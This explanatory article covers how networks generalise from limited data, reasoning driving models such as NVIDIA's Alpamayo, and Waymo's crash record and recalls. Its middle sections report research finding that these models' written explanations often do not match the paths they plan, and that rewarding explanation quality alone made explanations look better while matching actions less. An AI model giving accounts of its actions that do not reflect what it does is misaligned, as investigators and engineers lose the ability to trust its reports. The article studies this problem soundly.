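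For some tables, this never worked. When the operation was $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ on the same clock, the networks memorised their training data but didn't find the rule, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. That operation has a short formula, so a problem can have structure that a particular network won't find within a reasonable time.

Even the networks that succeeded used far more data than a learner would need if it already knew the table was clock addition with scrambled symbols. Such a learner could reconstruct the table from a single row, 97 of its 9,409 entries. The row for "plus one", for example, shows which symbol follows each symbol around the clock. A network also has to discover that the rule is clock addition, and most of its data goes into that rather than into working out the details.

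Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the same delay with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. They trace the delay to the overall size of a network's parameters. Many sizes allow a good fit to the training data, but only a narrow range also works for new cases.

It is unclear whether anything similar happens in driving. Clock arithmetic has one exact rule and no noise, while two good drivers can respond differently to the same lorry. The networks were also trained on a quarter to a half of all possible cases, and no fleet will ever record a comparable share of the combinations on real roads.

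### How many different tasks are enough

Lake and Baroni trained on 100,000 tasks, but would a hundred have done? Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how the number of tasks affects what a network learns. Each of their tasks has eight hidden numbers, $w_1$ to $w_8$. The network receives up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight inputs and a result,

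$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_8x_8 + \text{noise},$$

and has to predict the result for new inputs. The team trained networks on different numbers of tasks, from a handful to about a million, and tested them on tasks with hidden numbers they had never met.

A network can succeed in training in two ways. It can memorise the hidden numbers of every training task and check which set best fits the examples, which is the ideal strategy as long as no new tasks turn up. Or it can learn to calculate the hidden numbers from the examples, which works for any task.

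With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like memorisers and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they gradually moved toward calculating. The team then gave them more examples of the same tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra examples pushed the networks back toward memorising, but above it they improved the networks' performance on new tasks.

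Adding the same data can therefore help or harm, depending on how varied the existing data are. At the lower end of the threshold, a network had already trained on plenty of data for each task, about 7,800 sets of up to 16 examples.

Encouragingly, the threshold grew slowly as the problem got harder. Doubling the hidden numbers from eight to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of hidden numbers, so covering it densely would soon become infeasible. In the earlier example with five values per feature, going from 10 features to 20 raises the number of scenes from 9.8 million to about 95 trillion.

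The threshold depends on the network and how it is trained. It was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because that network had less room to memorise. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of text. Nobody knows how to count them in driving either, where each junction, city or type of hazard might be a task.

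Engineers can control the number of maps in a simulator. In self-play experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, adding maps cut the collision rate sharply, even without human data. This is consistent with the finding that a network can learn things from varied examples that it can't learn from repeated ones, though it doesn't demonstrate a threshold.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Real robots show a similar pattern. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 human demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a robot arm. Most of the experiments used two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The team separately varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations, then tested the robot in eight new rooms with objects it had never handled.

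Results kept improving as the team added rooms and objects, roughly as a power law. Extra demonstrations in the same rooms soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair of a room and an object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Once the team had 16 rooms, adding several objects in each made almost no difference either.

They then applied this recipe of 32 pairs, with 50 demonstrations each, to folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon. The robot folded the towels in 87.5 per cent of trials and unplugged the charger in 90 per cent, always in new rooms with new objects. Success varied considerably between rooms.

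For driving, this suggests that data from fifty more towns is more useful than data from fifty more trips through the same town. It fits the diminishing returns in Waymo's and NVIDIA's experiments, where much of the additional data resembled what the models had already been trained on.

However, the robot only had to handle new versions of the same task, with the same kinds of objects and no unexpected events such as a person falling in front of the arm. A 90 per cent success rate would be disastrous on the road, and reaching a high level takes much more variety. According to the team's fitted curve for the mouse task, raising the score from about 0.93 to 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs instead of 32, or 37 times as many rooms.

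Robots have since become more reliable in places that change little. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. Factories are designed to prevent surprises, so this result is weak evidence of how well the system would work in unfamiliar rooms.

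### Puzzles with unstated rules

The best-known test of inferring structure from a few examples is ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles devised by François Chollet. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

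On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. The company's own table gives 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Scores also rose outside the largest companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a separate competition, on a private set of puzzles, rose from 24.03 per cent in the previous year to 91.25 per cent in December 2026. The winning programs are open source and run offline.

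ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* records early scores close to zero, with 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard testing software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reached 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. Faisal reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100 per cent with the second kind of software.

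The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes from how the model retains its earlier findings. OpenAI had made the same point about an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize ran both tests itself and now reports both results. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning-effort setting.

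Astra also needed little experience of each game. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from tests with around 500 members of the public. Networks couldn't work out "jump twice" a few years earlier, but SCAN is now out of date as proof that neural networks can't infer structure from a few examples.

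These scores don't measure how much practice Astra had beforehand. It had learned from a huge amount of other material before it played its first game, and its developers may have trained it on many similar puzzles. Lake and Baroni's results suggest that practice on similar puzzles would help a great deal with new puzzles of the same family, and perhaps much less with anything outside it.

Driving differs from the games in ways that matter for safety. ARC Prize notes that its environments are deterministic and closed-ended, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Pedestrians, by contrast, can react differently to the same maneuver. A player can also press a button to learn what it does, while a car can't drive into a dark shape to learn whether it is a person. The games wait for the next move, and every player knows from the start that the rules are unfamiliar. A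 car has to detect within a second or so that a scene is unusual, and Koopman considers that step far from solved.

### The teenager who learns in twenty hours

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has often said that a teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Tesla's ten billion miles would be enough practice for nearly 17 million teenagers. LeCun takes the difference as a sign that current methods lack the model of how the world works that people learn mostly by observing it.

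People usually reply that the teenager didn't start from nothing. A 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, and in that time has seen objects fall, people change their minds and vehicles move. Many have fallen off a bicycle. In their first lesson, they would brake for a rider lying in the road, because they already know what a person is and what a car would do to one. In the twenty hours, they learn to use the pedals and mirrors and to judge a gap in traffic.

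Lin and colleagues in effect ran a small test of this reply. Their robot's vision network had first been trained on a large collection of ordinary images unrelated to the task, and the robot scored 0.90 out of 1 at pouring water. When they trained the same network from scratch on the same demonstrations, the robot scored 0.03. The demonstrations alone were not enough for this network, though a smaller one might have done better without the earlier training. The pretrained network also had to be adjusted to the task, since the robot scored zero when the team kept that network fixed.

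*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* describes how people extract abstract knowledge from earlier experience and use it to generalise from very little data. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* attributes deep learning's need for large amounts of data to its weak built-in assumptions, and notes that training on a broad mix of tasks can supply stronger ones. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may get better at combining words through years of practice, somewhat as their network did.

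Earlier experience explains only part of the gap, because Tesla's fleet has driven over 3,000 times as many hours as a teenager has been awake. But much of that driving is alike, whereas a child has varied experiences and can pick things up, drop them and push them over to see what happens. The evidence from SCAN, Raventós and colleagues' tasks and the robot's rooms suggests that more variety helps learning more than additional hours do.

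The comparison also overstates the teenager's ability. New drivers crash considerably more often than experienced ones, and twenty hours of practice isn't enough to make anyone a safe driver in fog or on ice. But the teenager does quickly learn to drive passably and respond sensibly to many things that no lesson covered. A driving model lacks the teenager's childhood experience, but engineers can start from a network that has already learned about the world beyond the road from text, pictures and video.

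## Driving models that reason about unfamiliar scenes

A vision-language model learns from a huge collection of text and images, most of which are unrelated to driving. The collection probably includes photographs of flooded streets and police cordons, and text about what happens to people who drive into them. A driving model built on such a network may need very few or no recordings of floods to stop in front of one.

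Suppose a fleet has recorded many closed roads but no floods. A model that learned only from these recordings might not stop at floodwater, which can look like a smooth brown surface. A reasoning driving model, which writes out an explanation before or while it plans, could write "the road ahead is flooded" and then plan a stop as it would at any other closed road. It would learn to recognize the flood from pretraining on text and images, and to stop at closed roads from driving data. If this worked for most unfamiliar scenes, it would greatly increase $g$, the share of unseen kinds of event that a model can handle. But identifying the flood doesn't help if the model then plans a path through it.

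### How Alpamayo turns images into a path

NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* describes one such model. In the main experiments, the model receives the last two seconds of images from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with the car's own recent motion. It can also take a route instruction. The model converts each image into about 160 tokens so it can process images and text in one sequence.

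The model then writes an explanation of about 40 tokens, which NVIDIA calls a "chain of causation". At some roadworks, for example, it wrote that the car was moving right to avoid construction barriers.

A separate part of the model, the path decoder, plans the next six seconds or so. Its output is a list of 64 accelerations and curvatures, one pair for each tenth of a second. The decoder starts with random values and corrects them in small steps:

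$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, r).$$

Here $a_t$ is the unfinished plan, $o$ is what the cameras and motion sensors recorded, $r$ is the written explanation, and $v$ is a correction the decoder has learned to make. With $\delta = 0.1$, ten steps turn noise into a plan. Different random starts can lead to different plans, such as passing a stopped bus or waiting behind it.

The correction depends on both $o$ and $r$, so the decoder can use the images directly, and the formula does not require it to follow the explanation.

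### Three stages of training

NVIDIA started from Cosmos-Reason, its own vision-language model, which it had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images of the physical world. The driving data came from a collection of 80,000 hours recorded in 25 countries.

The model first learns to output paths, then to imitate written explanations for 700,000 clips. Explanations in earlier data sets were often too vague, such as advice to "be cautious", or cited something that happened only later in the clip. If a driver brakes and a pedestrian appears a second later, an annotator who has watched the whole clip may give the pedestrian as the reason. A model trained on such explanations learns to invent causes it can't observe.

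To prevent this, NVIDIA's annotators usually choose a moment half a second before the car reacts. They note the relevant things visible in the two seconds before that moment, and only then watch the rest of the video and pick the driver's decision from a fixed list. People label about a tenth of the data this way, and large models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with several rewards. Another model grades each explanation from 0 to 5, and a simple program checks whether the path matches the explanation. Other terms penalise collisions, jerky driving and distance from the human path. NVIDIA tested different combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model.

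| Rewards | Explanation grade | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Explanation quality | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Explanation quality and match | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Explanation quality, match and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the quality of the explanations, they improved but matched what the car would do less closely. An engineer who read only the explanations would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Most of the reduction in close encounters came with the safety reward, which doesn't depend on the explanations.

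### NVIDIA's reported gains

To measure the value of explanations, NVIDIA trained the same base model on the same clips with and without them. Explanations reduced the average distance between the planned and human paths from 0.834 to 0.794 metres on ordinary clips, and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, or about 12 per cent, on difficult ones. The larger gain on difficult clips matches the proposal's prediction. However, these figures use only the planned path closest to the human's out of six, and a car on the road has no human path to use in choosing among them.

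NVIDIA also let the model drive through 75 difficult scenes in simulation. It left the road in 11 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for the version without explanations. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, which NVIDIA reports as a 25 per cent reduction. The drop amounts to less than one of the 75 scenes, and the margins of error are two to three percentage points. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the car.

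Alpamayo-R1 also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, though NVIDIA does not report the distance or a failure rate. In tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, however, it collided in most runs until it had extra training.

None of these tests separately measures the benefit of pretraining on text and images, because the versions with and without explanations both started from the same network.

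### Unfamiliar scenes in Germany

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested later versions of Alpamayo and several other models on KITScenes LongTail, a data set of 1,000 nine-second scenes. They recorded the scenes over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, on routes with many roadworks and junctions, and searched the recordings for closures, accidents and bad weather.

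Other kinds of scene count as rare if they are uncommon in nuScenes. About 88 per cent of nuScenes was recorded by day, so night driving qualifies. So does overtaking at over 100 kilometres an hour, because the cars in nuScenes never exceeded about 60. Both are common for German commuters. Alongside the rare scenes, the data set includes some ordinary junctions, which test whether a model follows instructions.

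A model plans five seconds of driving and is scored according to which of several reference paths its plan most resembles. Matching the human driver's path earns 10 points, the same manoeuvre at the wrong speed earns 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction earns 4. Leaving the road without crashing earns 1 point, and a crash earns 0. Imperfect matches score less, and jerky or winding paths lose up to two points. A plan that matches none of the references gets 3.5. The score therefore measures how well the plan follows the instruction as well as how safe it is, and a sensible emergency stop could get 3.5 if nobody had drawn a reference path for it in that scene.

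No model had trained on the 400 test scenes. The table gives the average scores on these scenes and the average distance from the human path.

| Model | Type | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | driving world model | 2.74 | 17.7 m |
| AutoVLA | reasoning driving model | 3.13 | 22.1 m |
| UniAD | conventional end-to-end | 3.29 | 10.9 m |
| DMAD | conventional end-to-end | 3.52 | 10.0 m |
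| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general-purpose | 3.57 | 8.4 m |
| OneVL | reasoning driving model | 3.91 | 3.7 m |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | general-purpose | 4.05 | 4.0 m |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general-purpose | 4.18 | 4.3 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | reasoning driving model | 4.69 | 3.3 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | reasoning driving model | 5.06 | 2.5 m |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. The results for three of the four reasoning driving models support this, but AutoVLA scored below both conventional models. Even Alpamayo 2 had a median score of 3.50, the score given to a plan that matches no reference path.

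The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, because more driving data could explain much of it. Researchers developed UniAD on nuScenes, which contains 5.6 hours of driving, while Alpamayo's developers had 80,000 hours, including motorways.

The general-purpose models are better evidence for the proposal. They had no special training in driving and received only the current front image, the car's past path and the instruction, yet all three scored higher than UniAD and DMAD. Something they learned from text, images or other tasks evidently helped them plan a path. But they may also have benefited from seeing the past path, since continuing at the same speed in the same direction is often a good guess.

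### Explanations that the car doesn't follow

Wagner and colleagues then checked whether the models' plans matched their explanations. In a mismatch, the explanation might be that the car will slow down and steer slightly left because the right side of its lane is closed, while the plan is to continue straight ahead at the same speed.

To measure this, the researchers divide the five seconds into the first three and the last two, and look for a steering action and an acceleration action in each part. A small language model turns the relevant text into a list of numbers, $z$. The program compares $z$ with a reference list $\mu_c$ for each possible action $c$, such as braking or steering left, and picks the most similar:

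$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \cos(z, \mu_c).$$

It then checks whether the planned path contains the same action. This method was 99 per cent accurate on reworded English descriptions of known actions, so misread wording is unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

All four actions matched in 50 per cent of scenes for the most consistent model and 3 per cent for the least consistent. The figure was 16 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5 and 14 per cent for Alpamayo 2. This standard is strict because a single mismatch counts against the whole scene. Alpamayo 1.5 matched 61 per cent of individual actions, and if the matches were independent, all four would agree in about $0.61^4$, or 14 per cent, of scenes.

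The result is still surprisingly low for Alpamayo 1.5, since NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to align its explanations with its actions, according to *VLADriveBench* (2026). The test's design may partly explain this. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 to explain at most one steering decision and one speed decision per clip, while the German test checks for two of each. A short explanation that mentions only braking for roadworks may not include all four decisions.

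### Which was better, the explanation or the plan?

A mismatch between the explanation and the planned path could mean that the path was right and the explanation was poor. To check this, Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of how a car moves to turn the actions in the explanation into a path. They also tested the driving models with the explanation hidden from the path decoder or left out.

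| Model | Normal plan | Plan without explanation | Path built from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Following the explanation improved the score for eight of the ten models with explanations, including all three general-purpose ones. AutoVLA would have beaten both conventional models if it had followed its explanations. Its weakness was therefore largely in turning a reasonable decision into a path, and engineers can fix that without collecting more rare scenes.

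The two Alpamayo models did worse when they followed their explanations. Wagner and colleagues describe them as good decoders that ignore a worse planner. That may underrate the explanations, because words such as "slow down" don't specify how hard to brake. Even the human driver's path scored only 5.93 out of 10 after the researchers reduced it to the same vocabulary and rebuilt it.

Removing the explanation hardly changed the scores of any of the four driving models. When the researchers made the Alpamayo models generate increasingly random text, until it was nonsense, the quality of the plans fell much less than the plans' agreement with the text. This is possible because Alpamayo's path decoder has access to everything the language model has stored about the scene, including the images (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026).

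Alpamayo's lead over UniAD therefore doesn't come from using its own explanation to plan. It could come from pretraining, more driving data, or what the network learned from being trained to produce explanations.

The mismatch matters for safety because investigators can't rely on a model's explanation to learn why a car did something. Engineers also can't count a correct explanation as a correct response, since a model might write "the road is flooded" and still plan to drive on.

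### Waymo's rare scenes and human ratings

In their WOD-E2E data set, Xu and colleagues at Waymo define rarity by how seldom a scene appears in the company's own logs. The data set contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, which adds up to 22.3 hours, although they report a total of about 12.

Because a rare scene often allows several good responses, they asked trained raters to score three possible paths for each scene. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two for a safety problem, a late reaction or breaking the law, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's plan gets the full score $s$ of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Beyond that, the score is

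$$s \times 0.1^{\,d-1},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At twice the permitted distance, only a tenth of the score would remain, but every plan gets at least 4.

Among the methods Xu and colleagues describe, the reasoning model Poutine scored highest, at 7.99. UniPlan and DiffusionLTF, which write no explanations, scored 7.78 and 7.72. HMVLM, another reasoning model, scored 7.74, and AutoVLA scored 7.56, practically the same as a small model with no language component. Poutine's reinforcement learning also used the rater score itself as the reward. Xu and colleagues consider this the main reason Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA did, so Poutine's lead isn't clear evidence that reasoning helps.

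The ratings were meant to replace distance from a single recorded path. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two measures across 19 submissions.

Sun and colleagues argue that neither measure captures safety. In their study, their re-creation of Poutine added a danger more often than any other model. Even among the plans with the highest rater scores, 40 per cent added a danger.

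The permitted distances help explain why. At normal city speeds and above, a plan can be up to 1.8 metres to either side of a rated path after five seconds and still get the full score. If a rated path passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, a plan that hits the cyclist can get the same score as one that gives them more room.

The threat labels also have a weakness, since people outside the research team agreed less often about what was dangerous. But the scenes where two models had trouble, according to the threat labels, overlapped by 73 per cent, while the worst tenth of each model's scenes by rater score overlapped by only 25 per cent. This suggests that, compared with rater scores, the threat labels depend more on the difficulty of the scene and less on the quirks of a particular model.

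### Motional's test of explanations as training material

A larger data set comes from the driving company Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, selected 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from Motional's logs in several American cities. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the difficulty of each candidate from 1 to 10, and people checked everything rated 5 or higher. A clip with an odd object qualified only if the object made the car brake, yield or otherwise change what it was doing, as a sofa in the lane would but one on the pavement would not.

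The clips are labelled with descriptions of where things are, explanations of the driver's decision, and judgements of what would happen if the car did something else. Huang and colleagues used the clips to train several versions of a driving model, nuVLA, that differed only in which of these labels they learned from. None of the versions in the table wrote explanations while planning.

| Labels used in training, besides the human path | Planning score (out of 100) |
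|---|---|
| None | 65.0 |
| Descriptions of positions | 70.6 |
| Explanations of decisions | 70.9 |
| Positions, decisions and alternatives | 73.1 |

Here, training on explanations clearly helped, even though the model didn't have to write any while driving. This fits the German result that hiding Alpamayo's explanations made little difference to its plans. But training on descriptions of positions helped almost as much, so part of the benefit may come from giving the network more information about each scene.

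Alpamayo 1.5, which had not trained on these clips, scored 50.5, while UniAD, which had, scored 55.7. Half of the weight on driving quality goes to how closely a model's path resembles the human driver's, and Alpamayo did much worse on that measure. If it had matched UniAD there, with its other results unchanged, its total would have been about 56. The two models had similar results for collisions and staying on the road, so Alpamayo's lower score doesn't establish that it drove more dangerously.

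Huang and colleagues also asked general-purpose models about the scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69 per cent of multiple-choice questions about geometry, but only 4 per cent of questions that required a number. When it predicted another road user's path over the next five seconds, none of its predictions were within a metre of the real path on average. Training on the clips raised the multiple-choice score of an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 41 to 92 per cent, but none of its predicted paths were that close either.

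Captioned photographs rarely include accurate distances, which seriously limits how much pretraining can contribute. A network may have learned from photographs what a fallen rider is and why a car must not hit one, but stopping in time also requires an accurate distance to the rider, which the network has to get from driving data or other sensors.

### Delay and computing in the car

NVIDIA found that Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan on one of the company's professional graphics processors, including 70 milliseconds to write an explanation. A car going 30 miles an hour travels a little under a metre in those 70 milliseconds, which seems acceptable if the explanation helps.

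Other measurements are less favourable. When Huang and colleagues trained a version of nuVLA to write its reasoning before planning, it took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2, and its planning score was slightly lower, at 70.2 instead of 70.9. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 20 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. According to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the ten-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo-R1 needs about 23.7 gigabytes of graphics memory and spends 78.5 per cent of its running time generating text.

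Faster chips will reduce the delay, and engineers can already avoid most of it by using explanations only in training. NVIDIA also suggests having the car reason only in critical or ambiguous scenes. The car would then need a quick way to recognise such scenes without reasoning, which is the difficulty Koopman pointed out.

### Rare on the road, common in photographs

The three data sets define rarity by comparison with nuScenes, by frequency in Waymo's logs, and by difficulty and effect on driving. None of these definitions takes into account a model's pretraining data. Flooded streets, for example, may be missing from every driving log but appear in thousands of news photographs used in pretraining.

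Supporters of reasoning models can fairly answer that the models are meant to apply knowledge from general text and images to driving, so a car that stops for a flood because its model learned from news photographs still counts as a success. But that success would be little evidence that the car can handle dangers that are also rare in text and images, such as an odd combination of road layout, glare and a half-hidden vehicle.

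A direct test of pretraining would be to remove every flood from the driving data, then compare a pretrained network with an identical one trained only on driving. In a similar comparison on robots by Lin and colleagues, pretraining did much better, but the task was pouring water, not driving.

Using language models to find rare scenes may also make the tests too easy for driving models built on similar networks. Gemini selected the candidates for Motional's data set and helped find unusual objects for Waymo's data set. If Gemini rated a dangerous scene as ordinary, nobody on Motional's project would have reviewed it. The test would then leave out some of the scenes most likely to confuse a driving model that reasons.

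## Waymo's robotaxis among school buses, floods and emergency scenes

Waymo's service tests a driving system against whatever turns up on public roads. Its driverless fleet had 4,488 cars in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars crash far less often than human drivers, but in the previous 14 months they had repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes.

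### The crash record

Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. It reported 95 per cent with data to the end of June, when the total reached 271.3 million miles. The percentages include crashes that other drivers caused. The table shows the approximate numbers used to calculate them.

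| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction would be between about 85 and 99 per cent. The figure for all injuries depends more on an assumption, because Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The human rates also leave out freeways, where several of the failures described below happened.

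The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with NHTSA and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

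IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81 per cent in injury crashes. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge each crash by hand, but in one respect their method works against Waymo, because they counted every Waymo crash that warranted a report but only the human crashes that people did report, which is around half of the total.

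### Why a good average can hide bad failures

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, notes that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or inattentive. Waymo's cars have a large advantage at intersections, where a driver who looks away for two seconds can miss a red light. Cars cross intersections on every trip, so this advantage has a large effect on the average crash rate. A police officer waving traffic through a red light is much rarer, and paying attention isn't enough to handle it.

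Most of the failures in this section also caused no crash. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 100 school buses, and one such pass in a thousand seriously injured a child. The expected number of serious crashes would rise from 3 to 3.1, and Waymo's reduction would shrink by less than 0.2 percentage points. An ambulance stuck behind a stationary robotaxi wouldn't affect the figure, even if the patient died. Streetsblog makes the same point about blocked emergency crews and school buses in an opinion piece on federal standards.

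### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the cause to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. The software already had a feature that keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

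In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November. In December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The cars detected the bus and slowed, and this failure appeared only after an update to another part of the system, so a shortage of school-bus recordings doesn't explain it. Engineers could catch such a fault by replaying old school-bus encounters with each new release, provided the simulated car has to wait as long as real cars do.

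The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, more than Waymo's 12 citations, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email that Topka (2025) of NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The district said five of the violations came in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates. Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, since the rollout took until 17 November.

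Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes its software update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

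A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a wide street in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

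In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) cites the agency's filing, which found that most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and has not concluded that the recall failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

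"Most" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. Even if the correction had halved the monthly number of incidents, the next eight months would still have produced twice as many as those two. The filing does show that the violations continued. Outsiders would need the number of incidents and of encounters with school buses in each period to work out how much the correction helped.

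### Floodwater that the software detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. Researchers testing reasoning models were worried about a very similar failure, in which a model identifies a danger and then plans a path into it. The report doesn't explain why the car kept going. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so the planner may have had to balance two dangers and given the water too little weight.

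The same day, Waymo began using weather information and map changes to keep its cars out of areas when the risk of flooding there was high. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. Under the restriction, people use forecasts to identify the danger in advance, so the car doesn't have to recognise it. This should work for storms, but not for floods that can't be forecast, such as one from a burst water main.

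### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to a failure to recognise the signs. In the Bay Area, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when a car might be in one. It also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone, then resumed freeway service on 25 June.

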